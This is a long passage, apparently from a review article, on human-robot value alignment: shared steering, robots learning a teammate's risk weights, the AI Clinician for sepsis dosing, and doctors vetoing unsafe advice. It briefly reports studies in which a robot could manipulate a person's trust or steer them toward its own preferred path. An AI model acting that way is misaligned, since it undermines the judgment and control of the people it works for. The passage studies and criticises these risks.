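The machine needed only to observe the person's actions and measure its own cost, unlike the planners that influence other drivers, which need an estimate of the person's objective. This could matter for shared steering, because a guiding spring is also a rule for responding to a person, and its stiffness corresponds to L. A machine that tuned its stiffness by trial and error might likewise find a setting that makes its preferred path the easiest one for the driver. But the driver would feel the machine's force, whereas Chasnov and colleagues hid the machine's actions, and nobody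 in their experiments could get hurt.

The same method could help people if the machine's objective were to benefit them. Chasnov and colleagues give the example of a walking aid that minimizes the energy its wearer uses. They suggest that the algorithms may need limits when the machine's objective conflicts with the person's.

### Who has to avoid the obstacle

A person and a robot carrying something together may agree on where to take it but not on who should make the effort to avoid obstacles. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, modeled this with a 3-meter load. Each partner holds one end and tries to reach its own final position with little effort. Together they must stay the right distance apart and keep the whole load clear of obstacles.

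In such a game, each shared requirement has a "price", written σ, which measures how strongly it pushes a partner to change its plans. Pustilnik and Borrelli divide this price unequally:

person's price = α × σ

robot's price = (1 − α) × σ

If α is 0.5, both are equally responsible. If it is 0.05, the robot carries 95 percent of the responsibility.

Suppose the robot and the person must move sideways by a total of 60 cm to clear a pillar, and moving takes equal effort for both. With equal responsibility, the robot plans to move 30 cm and expects the person to move the other 30. If the person walks straight on, the robot detects the shortfall only as the pillar gets closer, when it has less time to correct it. With α at 0.05, the robot expects just 3 cm from the person and immediately starts moving the other 57 cm.

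Pustilnik and Borrelli tested this in simulation, running 200 trials for each value of α. The simulated person followed a preset path with random variations and did not respond to the robot. The load stayed clear of the obstacles in 75 percent of trials when α was 0.05 and in 59.5 percent when it was 0.5. The more responsible robot also used slightly less effort on average, presumably because early corrections can be gentler than late ones.

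This test favors a robot that expects no help, because the simulated person never gives any. A real person may step aside when the robot does, and the two corrections together could be too large. People who learn that the robot always makes room may also stop watching for obstacles, which would be dangerous if the robot missed one. Even the best setting failed in a quarter of the trials, although the simulated robot could move twice as fast as the person. Pustilnik and Borrelli suggest that a robot could change α during the task, for example by warning the person to take more responsibility when it can't find a safe path.

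## A search robot that learns how much risk its teammate accepts

A machine that only gives advice has less evidence of what a person wants than one that shares a steering wheel with them, because it observes only whether the person follows the advice, not how hard they push on the wheel. Researchers at the University of Michigan and their colleagues have studied how much a robot can learn from this limited evidence and whether it should adopt the preferences it learns as its own, which they call value alignment.

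In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) use a video game in which a participant plays a soldier searching 40 buildings for armed gunmen. A drone scans each building and reports the chance that a threat is inside. The robot, here a program that gives advice, then recommends either going straight in or waiting for an armored rescue vehicle. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy and protects the soldier completely. A soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. The participant makes every decision and has 25 minutes for the mission. In the main study, Bhat and Shi told participants to protect the soldier's health and finish quickly, and let them decide how much each goal mattered.

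### Same threat, opposite advice

The person and the robot each have an objective of the same form:

reward = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the importance of health. In simulations of the task, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, counted meeting a threat unprotected as a health loss of 10 and waiting for the vehicle as a time loss of 10. If the chance of a threat is p, going straight in costs 10 × w × p on average, and waiting costs 10 × (1 − w). Waiting is therefore better when

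p > (1 − w) / w

For a building with a 50 percent chance of a threat, this gives:

| Weight on health | Average cost of going straight in | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Go in |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 | Go in |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 3 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | Wait |

A person with a weight of 0.7 and a robot with a weight of 0.6 disagree about this building, although both give health more weight than time and have the same reading from the drone.

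### Learning from a rejected recommendation

The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of w and updates these probabilities after every choice the person makes. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an objective from behavior. It requires a model of how people respond to advice. The robot assumes that the person follows its advice with a probability equal to their current trust in it, t, and otherwise decides independently. Someone who decides independently usually picks the option that is better by their own weights, but sometimes slips. The overall chance that the person does what the robot recommends is

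t + (1 − t) × q

where q is the chance that they would pick that option when deciding independently.

Suppose the robot considers weights of 0.6 and 0.8 equally likely, and recommends going straight into a building with a 50 percent threat. Under the simulation's settings, a person deciding independently would wait for the vehicle 88 percent of the time with a weight of 0.8, and 27 percent of the time with a weight of 0.6. If the person rejects the advice and waits, the probability that their weight is 0.8 rises from 50 to 77 percent. If they follow the advice, that probability falls to 42 percent when their trust is 0.6, but only to 48 percent when their trust is 0.9.

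The robot therefore learns most from people who reject its advice and very little from someone who trusts it almost completely. A trusting person may follow advice that doesn't suit them, which gives the robot hardly any reason to change that advice.

The method also treats consistent mistakes as preferences. Someone with a weight of 0.65 should wait only when the threat is above 54 percent. If they misread a 30 percent threat as 60 percent, they will wait, and a robot that assumes they read it correctly will infer a weight of at least 0.77. If the robot adopts that weight, its advice will reflect the person's mistake.

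### How the model treats trust

The model represents trust by a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is

average trust = α / (α + β)

Each piece of good advice increases α and each piece of bad advice increases β, by amounts that differ from person to person. If α is 6 and β is 4, average trust is 0.6. If good advice then adds 1 to α, average trust rises to 0.64. If bad advice instead adds 2 to β, average trust falls to 0.5.

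Advice counts as good if, given what was actually in the building, the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights. Advice to wait for the vehicle therefore counts as a failure if the building turns out to be empty, even if a 50 percent chance of a threat made waiting sensible.

The robot uses this model to plan its recommendations for the whole mission, because advice that lowers the person's trust now will make them less likely to follow its advice later. Earlier simulations by Guo, Shi and Yang assumed that people do the opposite of what a robot they distrust recommends, and found that a robot planning this way could manipulate their trust unless its objective also rewarded it for gaining trust. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) says that its newer model of human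 behavior avoids this problem as long as the robot and the person have the same values. A robot that understands its partner but has different priorities might still gain from manipulating their trust.

### When different weights do little harm

In the 2024 simulations, a robot with the wrong weights lost the trust of simulated people mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, they trusted the robot almost regardless of its weights.

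The numbers in the earlier example suggest why. The drone's reading is usually near 10 percent for an empty building and near 90 percent for one with a gunman. Suppose the person's weight is 0.7 and the robot's is 0.5. At 10 percent, both prefer to go straight in. At 90 percent, the person wants the vehicle, but the robot still recommends going straight in. The two therefore disagree about roughly three buildings in ten if 30 percent have gunmen, and seven in ten if 70 percent do. In those buildings, the soldier gets hurt each time the person follows the robot's advice.

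Matching weights did not guarantee trust either. Trust was generally low when the robot and the person were both extremely averse to risk. With a weight of 0.95, for instance, waiting for the vehicle is the better choice whenever the threat is above about 5 percent, so the robot recommends it almost everywhere. If only 30 percent of the buildings contain a gunman, that advice looks like a waste of time at most of the others. The person shares the robot's priorities but judges it by results, so comes to see it as overcautious.

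These simulated people followed the trust model exactly, so the results show what the model implies, not how real people behave. In the human experiment reported alongside the simulations, 23 of the 40 buildings contained a gunman, so threats were common. Nobody appears to have tested whether real people tolerate a robot with different priorities when threats are rare.

### Three robots, two starting guesses

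Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the robot:

- The non-learner assumes that the person has the same weights as it does.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and uses them to predict the person's trust and choices, but still gives the advice that is best by its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and adopts them.

Each participant completed one mission with each version, and the researchers varied the order. After every building, participants rated their trust in the robot on a slider.

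In an earlier pilot with 12 engineering students, the adaptive learner received the highest trust ratings and the most agreement. Bhat and colleagues were still collecting data at that point, so the later samples may include some of the same people, and the pilot may not be independent evidence.

The main study consisted of two experiments in which the robot started with different guesses about people's weights. In one, with 30 students, it started from an estimate based on earlier players of the game, who had mostly favored health over time. In the other, with 24 students, it started by treating every weight as equally likely, so its average guess was 0.5.

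| | Good guess: non-learner | Good guess: non-adaptive | Good guess: adaptive | No information: non-learner | No information: non-adaptive | No information: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–100) | 73 | 71 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
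| Workload (0–100) | 37 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Team performance (0–100) | 61 | 60 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 52 |

When the robot started without information, adopting the person's weights clearly increased trust, agreement and willingness to rely on the robot, and reduced workload. Learning the weights without adopting them had almost no effect, evidently because people cared about the advice they received, and that advice stayed much the same.

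When the robot started with a good guess, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict. Drivers also found Sagheb and colleagues' adaptive car less predictable, although that car was adapting to influence them.

The benefit in the 24-person experiment may therefore have come more from correcting a bad setting than from personalization. The non-learner with a good guess earned an average trust of 73, while the adaptive learner that started without information reached 65, though the comparison is rough because these were different groups of people. If the experiment used the same penalties as the simulation, a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5 would almost never have recommended the vehicle. More than half of the buildings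 contained a gunman, so almost any cautious robot might have done better.

Personalization should matter more when people differ more. All the participants were students at one university, and the good guess came from a similar group. Among firefighters, soldiers and volunteers of different ages, an average weight would presumably suit fewer people. Bhat and Shi make this point but have not tested it on a more varied group.

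### Trust went up, but performance didn't clearly follow

The University of Michigan's press release for the study, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, says that both trust and team performance improve when a robot adapts. The published results support the claim about trust but not the one about performance. Without prior information, the adaptive learner's team scored about 6 points more than the non-learner's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had only 24 participants and their scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

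Bhat and colleagues think performance hardly changed because participants had enough information to decide for themselves. Participants could see the drone's reading and how long a search would take with and without the vehicle, so they made similar choices with all three robots, and the adaptive learner learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. That would explain the higher agreement and the lower workload. But a robot that recommends what a person already plans to do adds little to that person's judgment. Participants also felt they were performing better with this robot, although their scores showed no clear improvement. In a real search, that feeling could stop a team from looking for mistakes.

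High trust is therefore a doubtful goal in itself. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes keeping trust at a level sufficient for the task, which varies with the situation. The robot would monitor indirect signs of trust and adjust its behavior, but let people take responsibility when a decision requires a value judgment. How long a soldier should wait to avoid an injury is arguably such a judgment.

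### Are the person's weights right for the task?

The Michigan experiments could not show whether adopting a person's weights is good for the mission, because they had no independent standard for a good mission. The performance score was

performance = w × (% of health left) + (1 − w) × (% of time left)

with w set by the participant on a slider before the mission. A reckless participant who finished early with a badly injured soldier could score as well as a careful one. This is a fair way to measure whether people got what they wanted, but a commander or someone trapped in the last building might want something else.

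People also find it hard to choose a sensible weight in the abstract. Waiting for the vehicle uses 1 percent of the 25 minutes, while an unprotected encounter takes 5 percent of the soldier's health if the soldier starts with 100 points. A participant who sets the slider to the middle, a weight of 0.5, should therefore wait whenever the threat is above 20 percent. With the time and health losses used in the simulation, the same weight means never waiting. Someone who thinks of 0.5 as a reasonable balance may not realize how much its effect depends on the units.

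The stakes were also imaginary. A student whose character loses 5 points feels no pain, and a real soldier might be far more cautious. But using the vehicle at all 40 buildings would add ten minutes to the mission, which could be too long for an injured person waiting for help. A robot that had learned its weights from the soldier would account for that person's wait only if the soldier did.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) reports an experiment with an independent standard, because one of the robot's possible goals was better than the others. A robot that always helped people reach the goal they preferred had the highest trust ratings but performed worst, since people guided it toward a worse goal. A robot that always went for the best goal performed best but lost people's trust. A third robot adapted to the person but also allowed for the person adapting to it.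 It outperformed the robot that always followed people's preferences, without significantly lower trust ratings, and people trusted it more than the one that never adapted.

This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that matching a partner's preferences always helps the team. Bhat and colleagues also suspect that a robot should sometimes align only partly with its partner, especially one who is extremely averse to risk, but they leave the right compromise to future research. A simple compromise would be to average the two weights. If the person's weight is 0.9 and the robot's is 0.6, a robot using 0.75 would recommend waiting when the threat is above 33 percent. The threshold would be 11 percent with the person's weight and 67 percent with the robot's. Averaging is an improvement only if the robot's own weight has some justification, such as a rescue service's considered policy.

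The same question arises with a rehabilitation robot, one of the researchers' examples, which has to balance a patient's pain against long-term recovery. A patient may have good reasons to prefer a slower and less painful recovery, and a robot that overruled that preference would be disrespectful as well as annoying. But a tired patient may also choose exercises they will regret in a year. It is hard to tell from the choices made in one session whether a patient has good reasons or is just tired.

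### Preferences that change during the mission

Bhat and Shi's algorithm assumes that a person's weights stay the same throughout a mission. But someone with two minutes left may take risks they would have refused at the start, and someone whose soldier is almost dead may become more careful. If the robot averages over the whole mission, it will be too cautious for the person at some moments and too bold at others.

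The follow-up study *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) used online participants to learn how the weights change with the state of the mission. It then compared, in simulation, a robot that used these changing weights with one that used constant weights. The changing weights led to better trust and team performance, especially when the mission passed through a wider range of states. However, the researchers set the risk levels in the simulation to bring out a difference between the robots. They describe the simulation as a starting point for a study with human participants, which does not appear to have been published yet.

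### A misaligned shortlist can help

A machine can sometimes serve a person's preferences better when some of its own preferences differ. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) studied machines that shortlist options for a person, who makes the final choice. In their model, people have stable preferences but don't always recognize the option they would like best.

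In their example, Alice has three possible routes, and only the best one is useful to her. If she chooses among all three, she mistakes the second-best route for the best 10 percent of the time, but she never mistakes the worst for the best. A navigation program with exactly her preferences would shortlist the best and second-best routes, and she would still choose wrongly 10 percent of the time. A misaligned program that ranks the worst route above the second-best would shortlist the best and the worst, and she would always choose correctly because the route she confuses with the best would no longer be an option.

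Song and colleagues prove a more general result for two programs that are identical except that one reverses the order of two options. The reversal helps if these are the two options the person values least, but it hurts if one of them is the person's favorite, because the favorite is then less likely to make the shortlist. When only the favorite has any value, the best program ranks it first and all the other options in reverse order.

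Between these extremes, the result depends on how much the options are worth and how accurate the person is. The following illustration gives Alice some chance of choosing the worst route too:

| Value of best, second-best and worst route | Alice's errors | Average value with best and second-best | Average value with best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 2, 1 | Picks second-best 10% of the time, worst 5% | 90.2 | 95.1 |
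| 100, 95, 20 | Picks second-best 10% of the time, worst 5% | 99.5 | 96 |
| 100, 2, 1 | Picks at random | 51 | 50.5 |

The misaligned shortlist is better when the best route is worth far more than the others and Alice is reasonably good at recognizing it. If the second-best route is almost as good as the best, mistaking one for the other does little harm, and listing both is safer. If Alice can hardly tell the routes apart, an easier comparison helps her little, and she is better off with decent alternatives. Song and colleagues derive conditions that follow the same pattern.

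This result is theoretical, and its model leaves out some human habits. For instance, it assumes that the order of the shortlist doesn't influence people, which Song and colleagues say is almost certainly false. They also think the assumption that people know their own preferences imperfectly is more natural in lower-stakes settings, such as content recommendation. An emergency might make people less accurate, in which case an aligned program does better in the model.

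The result also doesn't justify giving a search robot the wrong weights. Alice's program differed from her only in how it ranked the routes she didn't want, and it kept her favorite on the list. The search task has only two options, so a robot that ranks them differently from its partner ranks a different one first. Song and colleagues prove that this kind of misalignment is harmful by the person's own standards. Misalignment could help more in planning the search, for example if the robot offered two of ten routes through the town and left out a tempting one that the team often mistakes for the safest.

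## Doctors and dosing advice in intensive care

The search robot could gain trust by adopting its partner's priorities, but a program that advises doctors on drug doses is useful only if it sometimes recommends a dose they would not have chosen. The doctor then has to judge whether that dose is an improvement or a dangerous mistake.

This is especially hard in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with fluids, usually a salt solution given through a drip, and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body and can also damage organs, while too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. If fluids alone can't maintain the pressure, the patient is in septic shock. More than 40 percent of these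 patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

Doctors have traditionally given fluids first to reach an average blood pressure of at least 65 mmHg, and added vasopressors if fluids were not enough. Trials have not shown which balance of the two is best. Critical Care Reviews' *Faith evidence and the stars* describes two trials, CLASSIC and CLOVERS, in which giving less fluid neither improved nor worsened survival. In a third trial, of children with severe infections in poorer countries, rapid infusions of fluid increased deaths.

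A treatment that makes no difference on average can still help some patients and harm others. Suppose giving less fluid raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points for half of patients and lowers it by 5 points for the other half. A trial would find no average difference, but giving each patient the right treatment would save 25 more people in every 1,000 than treating everyone the same way.

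### Learning doses from old records

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to find such differences with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Their AI Clinician could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

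The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, called states. Each action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, giving 25 possible actions. The program received 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died.

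The value of an action a in a state s is

Q(s, a) = sum over all next states s′ of T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)]

T is the chance of moving to state s′, estimated by counting what happened to earlier patients. R is the reward for arriving there, and V is the value of continuing from there with the best available doses. The discount γ is 0.99, so a reward three days away keeps about 83 percent of its value. In every state, the AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest Q.

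Suppose that 80 percent of patients survive after one combination of doses and 84 percent after another. Ignoring the discount, the first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 points and the second 68. The program will recommend the second even if it leaves the patient's blood pressure lower for the next four hours.

For safety, the researchers left out any change of state that followed a given action fewer than five times. The program therefore chose among treatments doctors had given, though some were rare. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5 percent of patients had received the recommended doses.

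### Ninety days and the next hour

The doctor and the AI Clinician have the same final goal, the patient's survival. But a doctor at the bedside can't know who will be alive in 90 days, so they work toward signs they can see now, such as blood pressure and urine output. The AI Clinician's reward gives these signs no value of their own.

Critics of the system objected that avoiding low blood pressure matters in itself. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. They also noted that treatments which improve short-term signs have sometimes worsened long-term survival, and wrote that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

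This is a good defense of the goal, but a distant goal is hard to learn from. The patients' records averaged about 14 blocks, and each ended in a single outcome that also depended on antibiotics, surgery and luck. Patients also care about more than survival, but the reward is the same for somebody who recovers fully and somebody who leaves hospital severely disabled.

Rewarding short-term progress as well gives the program more to learn from. OVISS, a later study, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to the usual norepinephrine. Its reward took away 20 points for a death and gave 1 point whenever the norepinephrine dose fell. But *ABC'S of AI* warns that such small rewards can add up and distort the advice. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, 20 dose reductions before a patient died would cancel the penalty for the death.

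### Results that looked too good

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on the records of 79,073 other admissions. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients would have received vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17. The researchers estimated the value of its advice at 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations.

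If we ignore the discount, 56.9 points correspond to 78 percent survival and 84.5 points to 92 percent. Better doses of two common drugs would then have prevented almost two thirds of deaths. This is hard to believe because large trials of the same drugs have found little or no effect.

The estimate is weak because nobody had followed the program's advice, so the researchers had to give more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to act as the program would have. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that, under this method, a program that never treated critically ill patients could score very well. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so hardly any of those who died would match the program's choices, and their deaths would barely affect the score.

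Something like this happened when critics calculated the value of giving no drugs at all, which often came out higher than the value of the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this calculation includes only patients healthy enough to need no drugs, and that their own program can't have benefited the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors do. This answers the extreme case, but subtler differences between patients could still make the program look better than it is. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the program's advice has a similar weakness as evidence, since patients who needed unusual doses may have been sicker to begin with.

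*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) also warns that, for the sickest patients, a rare treatment may look better than the usual ones only because a few patients happened to survive it. The usual treatments get low values because most of the sickest patients do badly on them.

The four-hour blocks also create a timing problem, because a summary of the patient's condition is complete only at the end of a block, but treatment may have started near the beginning. A program that pairs the two can treat a drug's effect as the reason a doctor gave the drug. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found this error in 80 percent of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own. In simulations, the affected programs recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Emory's account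 doesn't name the other systems, so the AI Clinician may or may not be among them.

Tang's team suggests pairing each treatment with the patient's condition in the previous block, but Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, show that this can reverse cause and effect in another way. If a doctor reacts to a bad reading within the same block, the reading will look like a result of the treatment. In their simulation, which involved diabetes rather than sepsis, programs trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the treatment they had learned from, even though tests on the same processed records predicted that they would do much better.

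### Four hazards

The AI Clinician's makers never presented it as ready for patients, and in 2019 they called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, then looked for advice that would be dangerous under almost any theory of sepsis. With expert clinicians, they defined four hazards:

| Hazard | When it applies | How often doctors did it in that situation |
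|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Average blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 54% |
| Maximum dose of vasopressor | Average blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Average blood pressure of 55 mmHg or less, and low pressure in the veins near the heart | 54% |
| Maximum dose of fluid | Normal blood pressure, more than 10 liters of accumulated fluid, and high pressure in the veins near the heart | 37% |

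Doctors made one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 of the 984,269 points in the records. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, a value they found by trial and error, and the number fell to 18,929. This is 12 percent lower than the doctors' number, but only 6 percent lower than the original program's.

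The researchers' "safety constraints" are penalties in the objective, which the program weighs against survival. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so a 30-point penalty counts the same as a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. If the program estimates from the records that a hazardous dose improves survival by more than that, it will still recommend the dose. A true safety limit would block all four choices, as a surgical robot stops its saw at the edge of the planned cut.

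But a strict limit would also block some good decisions. For example, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain, and they seem to tolerate low pressure in patients who are otherwise fairly well. Some patients in the records were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. The doctors' 54 percent is therefore not simply an error rate.

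The penalty reduced the estimated value of the program's advice from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that making the program safer reduced its performance only slightly. Part of the drop occurs because the new score includes the penalties. The scale is also hard to take literally. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, a value of 0 would mean that half the doctors' patients died, but about four in five survived.

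### Thirty-eight doctors and a mannequin

If the program can't be relied on to avoid dangerous doses, the doctor has to catch them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors do, using 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, all played by a mannequin. The ward had a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. The advice was unsafe in 76 of the 228 trials.

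The doctors examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. They then saw the program's recommendation and could change their minds or ask for a second opinion. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question separated advice that a doctor merely wouldn't have chosen from advice the doctor would block.

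| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctors who wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml per hour | 40 ml per hour |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

According to the study's abstract, 92 percent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes doctors who asked for senior help without stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, though nobody tested that. If requests for help don't count as rejections, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead, including about six where the doctor didn't ask for help.

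Unsafe advice also influenced doctors. It changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08, which is as wide as the AI Clinician's lowest dose range. So a doctor can reject an extreme dose and still adjust their own dose toward it. The doctors who adjusted their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, which is reassuring as long as a senior colleague is available.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's decision about stopping the dose. This worked in 5 percent of cases. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe dose agreed to let it go ahead. The abstract describes this as a change of dose, but the nurse was arguing about whether to stop the machine. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different, especially if a respected colleague made the argument.

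Real advice could be harder to judge, because the researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that doctors stopped. They also set no time limit, and the doctors had no other patients waiting. Because a third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doctors had more reason to stay alert than if they had seen hundreds of sensible ones in a row.

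### Do explanations help?

An explanation should help most when a doctor disagrees with the dose a program recommends. The doctor can read the reasons for the dose and reject it if they don't fit the patient, or may learn something if they do.

In the simulated ward, the screen showed four explanations next to each recommendation:

- how much better the program rated its advice than the alternatives
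- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five most important pieces of patient data
- the three past cases that had influenced the program most

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors' eyes rested on the program's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of this difference came from looks at the recommendation. The doctors looked at each explanation 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also did not return to the chart, monitor or patient significantly more often after unsafe advice.

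The doctors seem to have recognized the extreme doses without help, so the result is not strong evidence that explanations are useless. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real difference in attention. The explanation for a given patient was also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a doctor could detect unsafe advice from it only by noticing that the reasons didn't support the dose.

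Nagendran and colleagues review two experiments that give more cause for concern. In one, people without medical training followed advice more often if it came with an explanation, apparently regardless of the explanation's quality. In the other, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice on antidepressants. Designers may also learn little from asking doctors what they find useful. The doctors in the simulated ward rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings of the four types had no relation to how much they looked at each.

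An explanation might be more useful if it addressed the disagreement directly, which none of the four did. The program could compare its dose with the doctor's, show how many similar patients had received each, and list relevant information it lacks, such as whether the patient recently had a brain hemorrhage. The doctor could then check whether the disagreement comes from different information or different goals.

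### The cost of saying no

Doctors would have stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. Nagendran and colleagues consider too much reluctance to use AI less dangerous than too much trust, because a patient whose doctor rejects the advice still receives the usual care. Reluctance is safer legally, since a doctor who follows a strange recommendation and loses the patient has much more to explain than one who followed normal practice. But if the recommendation would have worked better, the doctor's caution leaves the patient worse off.

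How much is lost when doctors reject advice depends on how often the advice is unsafe. If 10 in 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and doctors reject the same shares of safe and unsafe advice as in the experiment, they will reject about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones, so 97 percent of the advice they reject will be safe.

Let u be the share of advice that is unsafe, H the harm from following it, and B the benefit lost when a doctor rejects safe advice. The doctors' vetoes do more good than harm if

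0.83 × u × H > 0.29 × (1 − u) × B

H has to be at least about three times B when one recommendation in ten is unsafe, and about 35 times B when one in a hundred is. An extreme dose of vasopressor may well be that much worse than a missed improvement, so the veto can still be worth having.

B may also be close to zero. In the experiment, a recommendation counted as safe if it avoided extreme doses, and nobody showed that it was better than the doctor's own choice. The doctors' first choices of fluid differed from the group's average by 217 ml per hour, even though they had the same information about each patient. If colleagues differ that much, a difference between a doctor and a program doesn't show that either is wrong.

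Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A program that is better than doctors on average will sometimes recommend things they wouldn't do, and some of these recommendations will be mistakes. Doctors who reject everything unfamiliar lose the program's benefit, but accepting everything leaves them no protection against its mistakes. A second opinion from a senior doctor helps with the extreme cases, but the senior doctor doesn't know the best dose for a particular patient either. Only a trial comparing patients treated with and without the advice can show whether following it is better on average.

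### Few tests on patients

Such trials are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that used past records to train treatment programs by reinforcement learning. Only three had tested their programs on people in a prospective trial.

The AI Clinician has moved slowly toward clinical use. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it first in "shadow mode", with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty, and then to show them the advice. A further study, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, was to check whether the software works reliably in real time in four intensive care units. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2*, last updated in February 2023, gives June 2023 as the planned end date. No results on patient outcomes appear to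 have been published.

Other projects are also at an early stage. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) uses past records to predict how much fluid suits each emergency patient. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a test planned by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, in which clinicians will judge treatment plans written by an AI or by people. The plans will not be used on patients.

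The VASSPR trial, from October 2026, shows why such predictions need testing. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reports that OVISS had linked earlier vasopressin use to lower mortality in past records. VASSPR randomly assigned hospitals to recommend starting vasopressin at either a low dose of other vasopressors (early) or a high dose (late). Among 3,959 patients, 31.8 percent died within 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0 percent under the late one, which was not a significant reduction, according to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026).

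VASSPR applied the same threshold to all patients in a hospital, while the learned rule in OVISS chooses the moment for each patient, so VASSPR does not refute OVISS. Many patients also didn't receive the treatment their hospital's strategy favored. Among the patients the choice of strategy was most likely to affect, 68 percent received vasopressin under the early strategy and 43 percent under the late one. Still, a doctor who had refused to follow a program's recommendation to start vasopressin early would have had a reasonable case.

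## Insulin pumps and patients who want a different dose

A doctor who disagrees with a dosing program can give a different dose, but a patient who wears an automated insulin pump has less freedom, because the pump delivers the drug itself and limits what the patient can order. Some patients get around these limits by entering meals they haven't eaten.

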